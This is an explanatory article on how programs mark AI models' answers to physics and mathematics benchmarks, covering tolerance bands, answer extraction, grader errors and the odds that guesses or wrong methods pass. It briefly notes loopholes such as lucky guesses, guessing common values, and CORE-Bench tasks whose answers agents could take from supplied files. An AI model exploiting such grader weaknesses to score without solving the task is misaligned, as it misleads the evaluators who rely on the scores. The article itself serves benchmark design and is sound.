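# Automatic marking of scientific answers from AI models: tolerance bands, multiple choice and scripted graders

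## How does a program mark a scientific answer?

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Most benchmarks in physics and mathematics rely on final-answer grading. The people who build the benchmark store one result for each problem, called the reference answer. A model writes out a solution, and a program called the grader marks it by comparing the final result with the reference answer, ignoring the derivation. Process grading, which marks the steps as well as the result, is much harder to automate.

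Researchers use programs to mark answers mainly because there are so many. In *Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning*, Zhu, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested each model five times on each of 70 research-level physics problems, producing 350 solutions per model. Many of these were in specialisms where few people could check the work.

### From a response to a mark

PRISM-Physics, a benchmark of advanced physics questions, includes an exercise whose opening part is to find how long a diver takes to fall from rest from a board 10 m above the water, with gravitational acceleration of 9.8 m/s². The diver hits the water at √(2 × 9.8 × 10) = 14 m/s, and dividing by 9.8 gives a time of about 1.43 s. The reference answer is 1.43 s.

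A model's response to a question about how long a diver takes to fall 10 m might fill half a page and contain the numbers 10, 9.8, 196, 14 and 1.43. The grader has to find the number that the model gives as its final answer, a step called answer extraction. Taking the last number fails on the sentence "the diver needs 1.43 s to fall 10 m", because it returns 10. Benchmarks therefore often require the model to mark its final answer. In a benchmark on scientific images described in the *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* of Artificial Analysis, an evaluation company, the model must end with a line that begins "ANSWER:", and the software takes whatever follows the last such marker.

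The program then normalises the extracted answer and the reference answer, which means putting them into a common form. Without this step, a program that compares characters would treat "1.43 s", "1.430 seconds" and "1430 ms" as three different answers, although they are the same length of time. For a data analysis benchmark, Artificial Analysis lists differences that should not affect the mark: thousands separators, currency symbols, stray spaces, trailing zeros, and whether a value is written as 12.84% or 0.1284.

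How a grader compares answers depends on the type of answer. For multiple choice, it checks the letter. For a formula, it uses an equivalence check, which tests whether two expressions mean the same thing even if they are written differently. For a number, it usually applies a tolerance band, the range around the reference answer that counts as correct. Suppose the reference answer is 1.43 s and the model answers 1.4286 s. An exact comparison rejects the model's answer, although it is more precise. A relative tolerance scales with the reference answer, so a tolerance of 1% accepts anything from 1.4157 to 1.4443 s. An absolute tolerance is a fixed amount, so a tolerance of 0.01 s accepts anything from 1.42 to 1.44 s. Both bands include the model's answer.

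Finally, the program gives the answer a score, usually 1 or 0. Some benchmarks also award partial credit. PHYBench, another physics benchmark, scores a formula by how closely its structure resembles the reference. Because a model may answer the same problem differently each time, evaluators run several attempts and report either the average score over k attempts (mean@k) or the share of problems the model solved in at least one of k attempts (pass@k).

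### Wrong marks and their causes

A grader can mark a correct answer as incorrect (a false rejection) or an incorrect answer as correct (a false acceptance).

The diver exercise produced a false rejection in practice. The full version has four parts: the fall, the diver's velocity as a function of depth under water, the depth at which the speed has dropped to a tenth, and the depth as a function of time. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol got every part right but the benchmark's grader gave it zero. The physicist who reviewed the case called the model's response and the reference "identical". They differ only in notation. For example, the model wrote the acceleration as dV/dt where the reference has d²x/dt², and wrote x(t) where the reference has x.

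A false acceptance can occur if a model uses 10 m/s² instead of the stated 9.8 m/s² and gets a time of √2, or about 1.414 s. A 1% band around 1.43 s just excludes this answer, but a 2% band, from 1.401 to 1.459 s, accepts it.

False acceptances are harder to find, because a benchmark's users tend to investigate low scores and the answers behind them. For four of the six benchmarks in the study by Ansari and colleagues, reviewers examined 250 questions on which the original grader had rejected the model's answer, but not the 252 on which it had accepted one. The study's "grader error" therefore covers only false rejections, and the audit of those four benchmarks could not have revealed a grader that was too lenient.

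In the diver case the grader was at fault, since the question was clear and the reference answer correct, but a wrong mark can also come from an error in the reference answer. One example is a problem from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-written questions in many subjects. The problem describes four stars as seen by two observers in relative motion and asks for the ratio (1 − cos θ₁₄)/(1 − cos θ₃₄), where θ₁₄ is the angle between stars 1 and 4, and θ₃₄ the angle between stars 3 and 4. The reference answer was −√2. GPT-5.6-Sol answered 2 − √2, and the reviewer agreed with the model, concluding that the reference solution had the right algebra but an arithmetic slip in the last line. The ratio can't be −√2, because a cosine never exceeds 1 and so neither the top nor the bottom of the fraction can be negative. A better grader would not help here, since the two answers really do differ,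 and a model that made the same slip would receive full marks.

Another fault is ambiguity, which may make more than one answer defensible. Problem 44 in CritPt asks for the lowest energy of the Kitaev honeycomb model, a theoretical model of interacting spins on a lattice, with the interaction strength set to 1. It does not specify what the 1 multiplies. Some physicists write the interaction as a product of two Pauli matrices, and others as a product of two spin operators, each half a Pauli matrix. The second product is a quarter of the first, so the energies differ by a factor of four. Both conventions are common, and the mark depends on whether the AI model uses the one the author intended. Other questions omit information needed to reach any answer. One item in PRISM-Physics asks for an electron's time of flight but gives neither a distance nor a speed. GPT-5.6-Sol replied that the time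 could not be determined from the information given, but the reference answer was 33 nanoseconds.

Ansari and colleagues counted both wrong reference answers and defective questions as "benchmark error". Even so, two physicists who independently classified the causes of 196 of the 250 rejections disagreed on 56. In 34 of those disagreements, one reviewer blamed the benchmark and the other blamed the grader. A third review decided each case, giving precedence to any defect in the question or the reference answer.

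Defects of this kind are common in mathematics benchmarks too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very difficult questions that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. The *Dataset Card for Omni-MATH-2* reports edits to 647 of 4,428 competition problems (14.6%), though some of the edits only repaired typesetting.

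### A grader written for one benchmark: CritPt

CritPt is a carefully made example of the four stages. More than 50 physicists wrote its 71 problems from scratch, drawing on their own fields of research, and each problem took an average of over 40 hours of expert work. Zhu and colleagues wrote the grader specifically for these problems and adapted the marking to individual answers.

In the 2025 version, the model answers in two steps. It first solves the problem in ordinary prose and mathematics, ending with a line headed "Final Answer:". The instructions ask for at least 12 significant digits when an exact value is not feasible and the problem does not fix the precision. A second prompt then gives the model a short Python template with a gap for the result and tells it to fill the gap without further reasoning. Zhu and colleagues separated the steps because writing code too early might distort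 the working, and because answers in a fixed template are easier to read by machine. The model under test therefore extracts its own answer and does much of the normalisation, so it loses the mark if it solves the physics but miscopies its own formula.

The grader extracts the code from the second reply and runs it in an isolated environment, with a default time limit of 30 seconds. The next step depends on the type of answer.

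- **Numbers.** The physicist who wrote the problem sets a tolerance band to suit its physical and numerical sensitivity. Where the result is exact, the grader demands agreement to 12 significant digits, which leaves room only for the rounding that computer arithmetic introduces. If the diver's time counted as an exact result, 10/7 s, then 1.42857142857 would pass and 1.43 would fail.
- **Formulas.** The grader passes both expressions to SymPy, a free software library for algebra. It tries SymPy's built-in equivalence checks and simplification, and then, where those are not enough, routines written for the particular expression.
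- **Functions.** Some results are too complicated for reliable algebra or have too many equivalent forms. For these the model supplies a working Python function, and the grader runs it on test cases that physicists chose to cover realistic values and extreme ones.

An answer with several parts is marked correct only if every part is right. This rule makes lucky guesses less likely to succeed, but it also increases the effect of other faults. Problem 44 requires two counts of quantum states as well as the energy, so a model that counts correctly but uses a convention for the energy other than the expected one scores zero. The same principle applies to yes-or-no questions, which appear rarely and only in sets.

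Zhu and colleagues have published one problem in full, on quantum error detection. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which are prone to errors. The problem uses a code that spreads two "logical" qubits over four physical ones, so that some errors can be detected, though not corrected. Each operation on a pair of qubits fails with probability p, in one of 15 equally likely ways. The task is to find how faithfully a certain circuit prepares a given logical state, as a function of p, if the experimenter discards every run with a detected error.

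An easier preliminary question gives the flavour. It concerns a simpler circuit and discards nothing. That circuit makes two entangled pairs of qubits, with one error-prone operation for each pair. Of the 15 possible errors, 3 leave such a pair unchanged and 12 spoil it, so each pair survives with probability 1 − 12p/15. Both must survive, which gives the reference answer:

$$F = \left(1 - \tfrac{12}{15}p\right)^2$$

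A model might just as well write (1 − 4p/5)², or 1 − 8p/5 + 16p²/25. All three are the same function, and establishing this is SymPy's job. The reference answer to the main question is a good deal less friendly. With its smaller fractions multiplied out, it comes to:

$$F = 1 - \frac{162000p^2 - 259200p^3 + 153600p^4 - 32768p^5}{253125 - 1147500p + 2376000p^2 - 2457600p^3 + 1269760p^4 - 262144p^5}$$

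A lucky guess is unlikely to produce this formula, and the authors generally chose results that are hard to guess. Asking for the whole formula matters here because its value at an error rate of 1% is about 0.99993. If the question had asked only for that value, almost any tolerance band would have accepted the answer "1", which some of the weaker models guessed, according to the physicist who reviewed the responses.

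In the 2025 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 failed all five attempts at the main question without tools. It succeeded in four of five attempts when it could run code, and in two of five when it could also search the web. Its mean@5 on this problem was therefore 80% with code and 40% with code and search, but the problem counts as solved under pass@5 in both cases. Every model from another company scored zero.

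Zhu and colleagues argue against two easier ways of marking: multiple choice and using a second language model as the judge. They object that multiple choice oversimplifies complex problems and invites guessing. They argue that a model judge's verdict can shift with superficial things like the wording of the prompt or the format of the answer, and that it is least reliable on material beyond the judge's own ability. This last problem is serious for research-level physics, where the judge may be no better than the model it marks. But the case against model judges rests on earlier studies of judge bias, and scripts are laborious to write and have their own trouble with format, as the diver's zero shows.

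CritPt's developers keep the answers to its 70 test problems private by running the grader on their own server, which accepts only complete sets of answers and returns only an overall score. Outsiders cannot see which answers it rejected, so Ansari and colleagues could not count the grader's errors, although their own re-marking suggested that grading accounted for much of the models' apparent weakness.

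Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark* still lists results for the original problems, with Claude Fable 5.2 first at 35.7%, and notes that the authors have since released a revised set, CritPt v2. The revision corrects errors and underspecified questions, and the model now submits its derivation and completed template together. The grader also needed repairs, and in November 2026 Artificial Analysis adopted the authors' improvements to it and marked every model on CritPt v2 again.

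## How close must a number be to count as correct?

For the diver's fall, a tolerance of 0.01 s and a tolerance of 1% gave nearly the same band. For most other answers they do not, and the choice between them decides which mistakes a grader lets through. Write r for the reference answer and x for the number that the model gives. With an absolute tolerance a, the grader accepts x when

$$|x - r| \le a$$

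With a relative tolerance δ, it accepts x when

$$|x - r| \le \delta\,|r|$$

The Python library NumPy has a function, `isclose`, that adds the two together:

$$|x - r| \le a + \delta\,|r|$$

By default, δ is 10⁻⁵ and a is 10⁻⁸. Some graders use the larger term instead of the sum. The sum is never more than twice the larger term, so this choice matters much less than the values of a and δ.

Teachers often round both numbers to n significant figures and accept the answer if the rounded values match. Whoever writes a problem can also set a range for that problem alone, as CritPt's physicists do.

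The table shows what four of these rules accept around four reference answers.

| Rule | r = 0 | r = 1.43 | r = 10,000 | r = 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute, a = 0.01 | ±0.01 | ±0.01 | ±0.01 | ±0.01 |
| Relative, δ = 1% | 0 only | ±0.0143 | ±100 | ±2.1 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| `isclose` with its defaults | ±10⁻⁸ | ±0.0000143 | ±0.1 | ±10⁻⁸ |
| Three significant figures | 0 only | 1.425 to 1.435 | 9,995 to 10,050 | 2.095 × 10⁻¹⁶ to 2.105 × 10⁻¹⁶ |

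The defaults of `isclose` suit a comparison between two computer calculations of the same quantity. They are far too strict for a reference answer rounded for a textbook, and would mark 1.4286 s wrong for the diver. Matching to three significant figures can allow a larger error in one direction than the other. If the reference answer is 10,000, the rule accepts answers that are nearly 50 too high but only 5 too low. It can also reject a pair of numbers that are closer together than a pair it accepts. For example, 1.4349 and 1.4351 do not match, although they differ by only 0.0002, while 1.4251 and 1.4349 match despite differing by 0.0098.

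### Zero, small numbers, whole numbers and units

Many physics problems have the answer zero, such as the net force on a body at rest. A relative band around zero has no width, so the grader fails a model that integrates numerically and reports 3 × 10⁻¹⁷, even though that answer is correct to within rounding error. The usual fix is an absolute floor, a minimum width that applies however small r is. The floor has to suit the quantity, because a force of 10⁻⁸ newtons is negligible on a bridge but large on a single atom. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (Yang and Wang, 2026) sets a separate floor for each family of problems in its engineering mechanics benchmark and uses it only for quantities that can be near zero.

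A floor that is too high causes false acceptances. *SCIBENCH* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of 869 college textbook problems. One asks for the ratio of the energy that a black body (an ideal radiator) at 298 K emits in blue light, at 450 nm, to the energy it emits in red light, at 700 nm. The reference answer is 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶, and GPT-4 answered 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶. The default settings of `isclose` would accept that wrong answer, as well as 0 and any other number smaller than a hundred-millionth.

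SciBench avoids this problem by storing only the leading number, 2.10, as the answer and treating the power of ten as part of the unit. But comparing only the leading numbers can hide large errors. GPT-4's working gives a ratio of about 4.39, with no power of ten, and only its last line reads 4.39 × 10⁻¹⁶. The calculation was wrong by a factor of about 2 × 10¹⁶, but the leading numbers differ only by a factor of two. If the working had given 2.1, the answer would have been marked correct.

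Wang and colleagues also round stored answers to three decimal places, so that √2/π becomes 0.450. The rounding is harmless at that size, but for an answer below 0.01 that is not in scientific notation, the rounding error alone can be as large as the tolerance. For example, a true value of 0.0044 would be stored as 0.004, and a model that correctly answered 0.0044 would differ from the stored value by 10%.

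With whole numbers, a relative tolerance fails at the large end. Suppose a problem asks for the number of ways to arrange something, and a model miscounts by one. The error |x − r| is 1, so the grader accepts the answer whenever

$$1 \le \delta\,|r| \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad |r| \ge \frac{1}{\delta}$$

With δ = 0.0001, an answer that is off by 1 passes only if the reference answer is at least 10,000. For a reference answer of 10,000, the permitted error is 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1, so 10,001 passes. For a reference answer of 9,999, the permitted error is 0.9999, so 10,000 fails. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, observed this change from failing to passing in a grader with that tolerance.

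The problem is worse for larger counts. Around 1,000,000, the same band includes 200 wrong whole numbers, 100 on each side. With a wider tolerance, the problem begins at smaller counts, at 100 for a tolerance of 1% and at 20 for 5%. Miscounting by one is a very common mistake in counting problems, so a grader should compare counts exactly, while still treating 10,000 and 10,000.0 as equal. However, a grader can't identify counts from the stored number alone, because 10,000 could also be a distance in metres, and comparing a measurement exactly would be absurd.

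The effect of an absolute tolerance depends on the unit. A tolerance of 0.01 means 10 milliseconds if the grader works in seconds, but 10 microseconds if it works in milliseconds. A relative tolerance stays the same under conversions that only multiply, but not under those that also shift the zero point, such as kelvin to Celsius. One per cent of 300 K is 3 degrees, while one per cent of the same temperature in Celsius, 26.85 °C, is about a quarter of a degree. On a logarithmic scale, a small relative tolerance can allow a much larger error in the underlying quantity. For example, a 1% band around pH 7.00 accepts 7.07, which corresponds to 15% fewer hydrogen ions. Angles wrap around at 360°, so 359.9° and 0.1° are only 0.2° apart even though the numbers differ by 359.8.

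A wider tolerance band cannot fix a difference of convention. The two readings of CritPt's problem 44 give energies that differ by a factor of four, so a band that accepted both would have to allow an error of at least 75%. Ansari and colleagues instead fixed the question by writing out the formula for the energy, including the Pauli matrices.

### Error propagation as a guide to width

A band ought to admit every answer that a correct method can produce. How far those answers spread depends on the problem, and the standard theory of error propagation gives an estimate. If an input z changes by a small fraction, the answer y changes by roughly κ times that fraction, where

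$$\kappa = \left|\frac{\partial \ln y}{\partial \ln z}\right|$$

The diver hits the water at a speed of √(2gh), so κ is 1/2 for g. Using 10 m/s² instead of 9.81 raises g by 1.9% and the speed by 0.96%, which a 1% band accepts. If the question specifies 9.8, as the diver exercise does, the same shortcut raises the speed by 1.02% and fails. Whether a 1% band catches the shortcut therefore depends on whether the question gives g as 9.81 or 9.8, which hardly anyone would intend.

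Exponentials are far more sensitive. The rate of many chemical and physical processes is proportional to exp(−E/kT), where E is an energy barrier, T the temperature and k Boltzmann's constant. Here κ equals E/kT for both E and T. When E/kT is 20, raising E by 1% multiplies the answer by exp(−0.2) = 0.82, a fall of 18%, and lowering it by 1% raises the answer by 22%. At 300 K, a barrier of 0.517 eV gives this ratio. A solver who rounds the barrier to 0.52 eV lowers the answer by 11% and fails a 5% band, though rounding by the same proportion would not matter in the diver problem.

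SciBench's black-body problem is of this kind. The full modern values of Planck's constant, the speed of light and Boltzmann's constant give a ratio of 2.08 × 10⁻¹⁶. Rounding each constant to four figures gives 2.10 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is the stored answer. The rounding changes the combination hc/k by only 0.024% but changes the answer by 0.9%, about 38 times as much. A 5% band would accept both answers, but a 0.5% band would fail a model for using more accurate constants than the textbook did.

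Yang and Wang build this sensitivity into their grader. For the harder of their two sets of problems, they accept an answer when

$$|x - r| \le \max(\rho\,|r|,\; a), \qquad \rho = \max(0.01,\; 0.001\,\kappa)$$

To find κ, they change each input by 0.1% up and down, solve the problem again, and keep the largest value. The band is wide enough to absorb roughly a 0.1% error in the most sensitive input. It stays at 1% until κ reaches 10, and then widens, to 2% when κ is 20. They leave out any problem with a κ above 50, so the relative tolerance never exceeds 5%. In the black-body problem, the most sensitive input is the 450 nm wavelength, with a κ of about 102. Their formula would give that problem a band of 10%, but their cap would have excluded it from the benchmark.

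It is reasonable to count every input, even a wavelength printed in the question and treated as exact, because a solver may round anywhere in the calculation, and rounding acts much like an error in an input. Without such rounding, a 10% band would be more generous than any correct solver needs. Everyone would use the same 450 nm, and correct answers would differ only because of what the question leaves open, mainly the physical constants and the numerical method. The rule can also be too tight, because it is based only on the most sensitive input. Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so three equally sensitive inputs would call for a band about 1.7 times as wide.

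The band must also exclude answers from wrong methods, and it may be better to do this by changing the problem than by changing the band. Yang and Wang kept a problem in the harder set only if every textbook shortcut on their list missed at least one of its numerical answers by more than 10%. They also required that other reasonable readings of the wording change the answer by no more than a third of the tolerance. They solved each problem by two independent methods, which had to agree to one part in a million, so that the band did not have to cover errors in the reference answer.

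They then marked their 14 models again with tolerance bands from a quarter of the chosen width to ten times it. The ranking stayed the same from the chosen width up to five times it. That is reassuring, but it doesn't show how much the scores changed.

### The widths that benchmarks chose

In SciBench, which first appeared in 2023, Wang and colleagues applied a relative tolerance of 5% to all the textbook problems, regardless of their sensitivity. The width suited the models of the time, which were poor at arithmetic. The best result was 43.22%, from GPT-4 using Python for the calculations. Wang and colleagues attributed 29.0% of the mistakes made by the weaker GPT-3.5, working without tools or special prompting, to calculation. A 5% tolerance allows for a good deal of careless rounding in intermediate steps, and in 2023 it was reasonable to treat that as separate from knowing the physics.

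That case for a wide band has weakened. Yang and Wang used a flat tolerance of 1%, with floors for quantities near zero, on their easier set, which covers standard single-topic mechanics. Eleven of the 13 models tested on this set solved at least 45 of the 52 problems, and four solved all 52, without a calculator or other tools. Current models can evidently complete a textbook calculation to within 1%. CritPt requires 12 significant digits where the result is exact, but its instructions to models include this requirement. A strict band is fair only if the question states the required precision and any constants that affect the last digits.

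Predictions of experiments need a different approach, because the correct answer can't be calculated. *SciPredict*, by Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, draws 405 questions from recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, and gives each numerical question a range of acceptable values. Models generally scored lower on these than on multiple-choice questions, and the paper calls numerical prediction the most stringent of its three formats. Doubling the width of every range would make the test less stringent and could only raise the numerical scores, so the gap between the formats depends partly on the widths chosen.

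### CORE-Bench: a band from three runs

Another way to set a band is to repeat the measurement, but *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) shows how this can go wrong. The benchmark tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of published papers in computer science, medicine and the social sciences. An agent is a model plus its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its work. At the hardest of three levels, the agent receives a paper's code and data without instructions for running them. It has to install the necessary software, run the code and answer questions about the output, such as what accuracy a classifier reached.

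Scientific code often involves random numbers, so two correct runs can give different results. The developers therefore ran each task three times by hand and used the results to calculate a 95% prediction interval, a range designed to contain the next run 95% of the time. For n runs with mean m and standard deviation s, the standard formula is

$$m \pm t\,s\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

where t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. With three runs t is 4.303 and the square root is 1.155, so the band is m ± 4.97s.

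If the three runs agree exactly, as they do whenever the code is deterministic, s is zero and the band shrinks to a single point. An agent then fails if it rounds its answer or if its computer's arithmetic differs in the last few digits, even though deterministic results should be the easiest to mark. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that lost the mark for answering 96.12 when the grader expected 96.124991….

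The fault came to light in December 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 42% with CORE-Agent, the benchmark's own scaffold. Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, ran the same model in a different scaffold, Claude Code, where it scored 78% under the same automatic grader. He also reported faults in the marking. In *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, the developers report that they then checked the model's responses by hand, marked eight tasks as correct, and removed another because its code needed a dataset that was no longer online, which raised the score to 95%.

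The scaffold added 36 percentage points and the re-marking about 17, for a total rise of 53. Anthropic's short account starts from 42% and lists the grading faults before the scaffold, which could lead readers to think that bad marking accounted for the whole rise. Some of the eight errors came from questions that allowed a second valid interpretation, not from the interval, and the developers do not say how many tasks fell into each group.

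The published figures also suggest that one task may have been marked too generously. The *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard gives the two scores as 77.78% and 95.5%, which correspond to 35 of 45 tasks and 42 of 44. If all eight re-marked tasks had previously counted as failures, adding them to the 35 passes would make 43. The total would be 42 only if the removed task was one of those 35 passes, even though its dataset was missing. It is unclear how the agent got that answer, but a later review of the benchmark, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), found 20 tasks whose answers an agent could obtain trivially from files already supplied with the paper's code.

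When the runs do differ, three runs can easily give a band that is too wide. Suppose they produce accuracies of 95%, 96% and 97%. The mean is 96% and s is one percentage point, so the band runs from 91.0% to 101.0%. Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so any possible answer above 91% would count as correct. With a great many runs and the same scatter, the band would be 96% ± 1.96 points, or about 94% to 98%.

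With a band of ten points, a grader could mark an answer correct even though it reports the wrong quantity, because values from the same table of results are often close together. Choosing or computing the wrong quantity was the largest group among the failures that Nadgir and colleagues classified, 18 of 56. In one of their tests, an agent calculated four measures of a method's performance and then reported the wrong one.

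The width also varies widely by chance. If the noise follows a normal distribution with true standard deviation σ, then for three runs s²/σ² follows an exponential distribution with mean 1. In the middle 90% of cases, s lies between 0.23σ and 1.73σ, so the half-width, 4.97s, ranges from 1.1σ to 8.6σ. Two tasks with equally noisy code can therefore get bands whose widths differ by a factor of more than seven. Over many tasks the intervals still contain 95% of correct runs, so even a perfect agent would fail about one noisy question in twenty. Ten runs would reduce the multiplier from 4.97 to 2.37 and make s much steadier, but would require more than three times as much computation.

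Three matching runs do not prove that the code is deterministic. One task asked for the label of a line in a plot, and the developers had obtained the same answer three times. When several agents failed the task without any visible mistake, Nadgir and colleagues ran the code twice more and found that the answer varied. If a run gives a different answer one time in five, three runs will still all give the usual answer about half the time.

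In version 1.1 of the benchmark, Nadgir and colleagues made four changes to the grading script:

- It accepts answers that fall just outside the interval, within the default tolerances of `isclose` at either end.
- It accepts an unrounded result where the stored answer is a rounded one.
- It treats the Boolean value True, a special data type in Python, as equal to the word "True". This affected one task.
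- It accepts more than one answer to certain questions. In one task, the title of a plot gives a value in full and the legend gives it to three decimal places, and either now counts. In another, the results contain three different p-values that fit the question.

For a reference answer of 96.124991, the first change allows an error of about 0.00096 instead of requiring an exact match. That covers differences between computers, but 96.12 is out by 0.005 and would still fail. The second change does not help either, because it covers a full-precision answer marked against a rounded reference, while Anthropic's example has a rounded answer and a full-precision reference. The answer 96.12 would pass only if it were specifically included in the list of alternative answers.

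Nadgir and colleagues used a better procedure in a separate experiment where people reproduced published results with and without an AI agent. The instructions were to round the reproduced value to as many decimal places as the paper printed, then check that the two matched to within about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. The code had to run twice more, to produce a prediction interval, only if they differed. Rounding first stops a deterministic result from failing because of its extra digits. A grader could handle 96.12 in a similar way, by rounding the reference answer to the precision of the response. It would need to require a minimum number of significant figures, because otherwise an answer of "100" could pass as a value rounded to the nearest hundred.

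The script changes were part of a wider repair. Nadgir and colleagues found grading errors in seven of the original 45 tasks, unclear or faulty questions in three, and a wrong reference answer in one. They also found four tasks that nobody could solve as set. They removed 16 tasks, mostly because of the shortcuts, and added ten, which left 39. They then used a language model to help classify the 56 failures from ten runs of the new version. Two failures came from precision or rounding and one from the format of the answer.

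## How often does a guess or a wrong method land inside the band?

Any band wide enough to forgive rounding also lets in some answers that owe nothing to physics. The simplest of these is a random number. Suppose a model knows that the reference answer r lies between 1 and 1,000, and nothing more. It guesses in such a way that each power of ten is equally likely, so a number between 1 and 10 comes up as often as one between 100 and 1,000. In other words, its guesses spread evenly over a logarithmic scale. With a relative tolerance of δ, the chance of a hit is the share of the scale that lies between (1 − δ)r and (1 + δ)r. Over D powers of ten it is

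$$p = \frac{1}{D}\,\log_{10}\frac{1+\delta}{1-\delta}$$

With δ = 5% and D = 3, p is 0.0435/3, or about 1.4%. The formula doesn't include the reference answer, so the chance is the same whether that answer is 2 or 200. With a tolerance of 1%, p falls to 0.29%.

A guesser's chance p of landing inside the band, 1.4%, hardly matters on one attempt. But the chance of at least one hit in k independent attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which is about 14% for ten attempts. Under pass@10, the guesser would therefore be counted as solving one problem in seven. Its expected mean@10 would still be 1.4%, because extra attempts don't change the expected proportion of hits.

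The formula applies only when the whole band lies inside the range, the model has the right sign, and the answer is a single number. If the model must also guess the sign, the chance halves. If three unrelated numbers must all be right, the chance falls to about three in a million. The formula also requires the guess to be unrelated to the answer, which is seldom true. For example, it is easy to estimate that the diver's fall from 10 m takes between one and two seconds. That narrows the range to a factor of two (D = 0.30), so a guess within it succeeds 14% of the time.

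| What the guesser knows | δ = 5%, one try | δ = 5%, ten tries | δ = 1%, one try | δ = 1%, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three powers of ten | 1.4% | 14% | 0.29% | 2.9% |
| One power of ten | 4.3% | 36% | 0.87% | 8.4% |
| A factor of two | 14% | 79% | 2.9% | 25% |

The ten-try columns are accurate only if the attempts are independent, and real attempts may not be. A model that makes the same guess every time gains nothing from repetition. Deliberately spaced guesses do better than random ones. With a 5% tolerance, seven of them can cover every value in a range that spans a factor of two.

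One defence is to require repeated success. Zhu and colleagues report both the average score on CritPt and the share of problems that a model gets right in at least four of five attempts. A blind guesser with a 1.4% chance would meet that stricter standard about once in 4.5 million problems. In their 2025 tests, GPT-5 with code and web search averaged 12.6% and met the stricter standard on 10.0% of the problems. The rule doesn't catch a model that always answers 1/2 to a certain kind of question, because all five attempts succeed when the answer happens to be 1/2.

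### Wrong methods with nearly right answers

The textbook formula for the period of a pendulum, T₀ = 2π√(L/g), holds only for small swings. For an amplitude of θ radians to each side, the true period is approximately

$$T \approx T_0\left(1 + \frac{\theta^2}{16} + \frac{11\,\theta^4}{3072}\right)$$

At 30° the correction factor for the pendulum's period is 1.0174, so the small-angle formula gives an answer 1.7% too low. That falls within a 5% band, as do the formula's answers for swings up to about 51°. The question may have specified 30° to test whether the solver corrects for a large swing, but a model that omits the correction still gets full marks.

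Relativity gives a similar case. A particle of mass m moving at a fifth of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 0.0206mc², while Newton's ½mv² gives 0.0200mc². The Newtonian answer is 3.0% low, so it passes with a 5% tolerance, as it would at any speed up to just over a quarter of the speed of light.

A 1% band would catch both mistakes, but many effects are smaller than that. The red spectral line of deuterium has a wavelength about 0.027% shorter than the same line of ordinary hydrogen, because the deuterium nucleus is heavier. A model that ignores the difference and gives hydrogen's wavelength would pass even a 0.1% band. Tightening the band further would start to reject answers calculated with rounded constants. Asking for the gap between the two lines, about 0.18 nm, is better because a model that ignores the nuclear mass then answers zero. For the pendulum, the question could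 ask for T/T₀ − 1, or use a larger swing, since the small-angle formula is 6.8% low at 60°. Under Yang and Wang's rule that every listed shortcut must miss by more than 10%, the amplitude would have to exceed about 73°.

Another remedy is to ask for a function and run it on several inputs, as CritPt's grader does for the most complicated answers. Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical physics benchmark (TPBench)*, do this for all 57 of their problems, which range from undergraduate to research level. Their illustration is a photon of energy E that scatters at an angle θ off an electron at rest. Its new angular frequency is

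$$\omega = \left[\frac{\hbar}{E} + \frac{\hbar\,(1-\cos\theta)}{m_e c^2}\right]^{-1}$$

A solver who forgets that the electron recoils would write ω = E/ħ. That answer is exactly right at θ = 0 and only 2% too high for a 10 keV photon scattered through 90°, but at 511 keV and 90° it is twice the true value. A single low-energy test would miss the mistake, but a set of inputs with a few high energies would expose it.

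A wrong answer can fall inside the band by coincidence. Chung and colleagues also gave OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini an integral that standard algebra software cannot solve exactly, and asked for a polynomial approximation accurate to within 10%. On some attempts o3-mini gave π/2 as the integral over the full range, but could not produce a proof when pressed. The numerical value is 1.652. Since π/2 is 1.571, or 4.9% lower, a grader that checked only this value with a 5% tolerance would have accepted it. The same grader would have rejected the experts' own approximation, 1.546, which is 6.4% low but meets the question's 10% requirement.

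### Common values, symmetry and patterns

Answers in physics cluster around certain values. Zhu and colleagues observe that elegant results are often 0, 1/2 or π, regardless of the system's details or how the answer is derived. In condensed matter physics, for example, materials with quite different microscopic structures can share the same topological number, a whole number that small changes to the material do not affect. A model can therefore give the usual value without analysing the particular material.

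Narrowing the band does not prevent lucky guesses when the answers are small whole numbers, because a guess can be exactly right. Suppose the answers to a set of questions are whole numbers from 0 to 9, each equally common. A random guess is then right one time in ten, even if the grader accepts only exact answers, and ten independent guesses include at least one right answer 65% of the time. If 0, 1 and 2 are more common than the rest, as they tend to be in practice, a guesser who favours them is right more than one time in ten.

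Symmetry also makes some answers easy to guess. Suppose a walker steps left or right on the toss of a fair coin, and the problem is to find the probability of getting three steps to the right of the start before getting three steps to the left. By symmetry, the answer is 1/2, and no calculation is necessary. If the coin instead favours the right with probability 0.6 and the left-hand limit is two steps, the answer is 135/211. The same standard method solves both versions, but hardly anyone would arrive at 135/211 without using it.

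False patterns in small cases are harder to guard against. In a well-known puzzle, every pair of n points on a circle is joined by a straight line, and the task is to find the largest number of regions this can create. For one to five points the counts are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. Doubling suggests 32 for six points, but the true count is 31. A 5% band would accept 32, which is only 3.2% too high. An exact comparison would reject it, but could not catch the same mistake in a question about five points, where doubling gives the correct count. A question about a larger case would easily expose the mistake, since at 20 points the true count is 5,036 and doubling gives 524,288.

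### Guess-resistant answers

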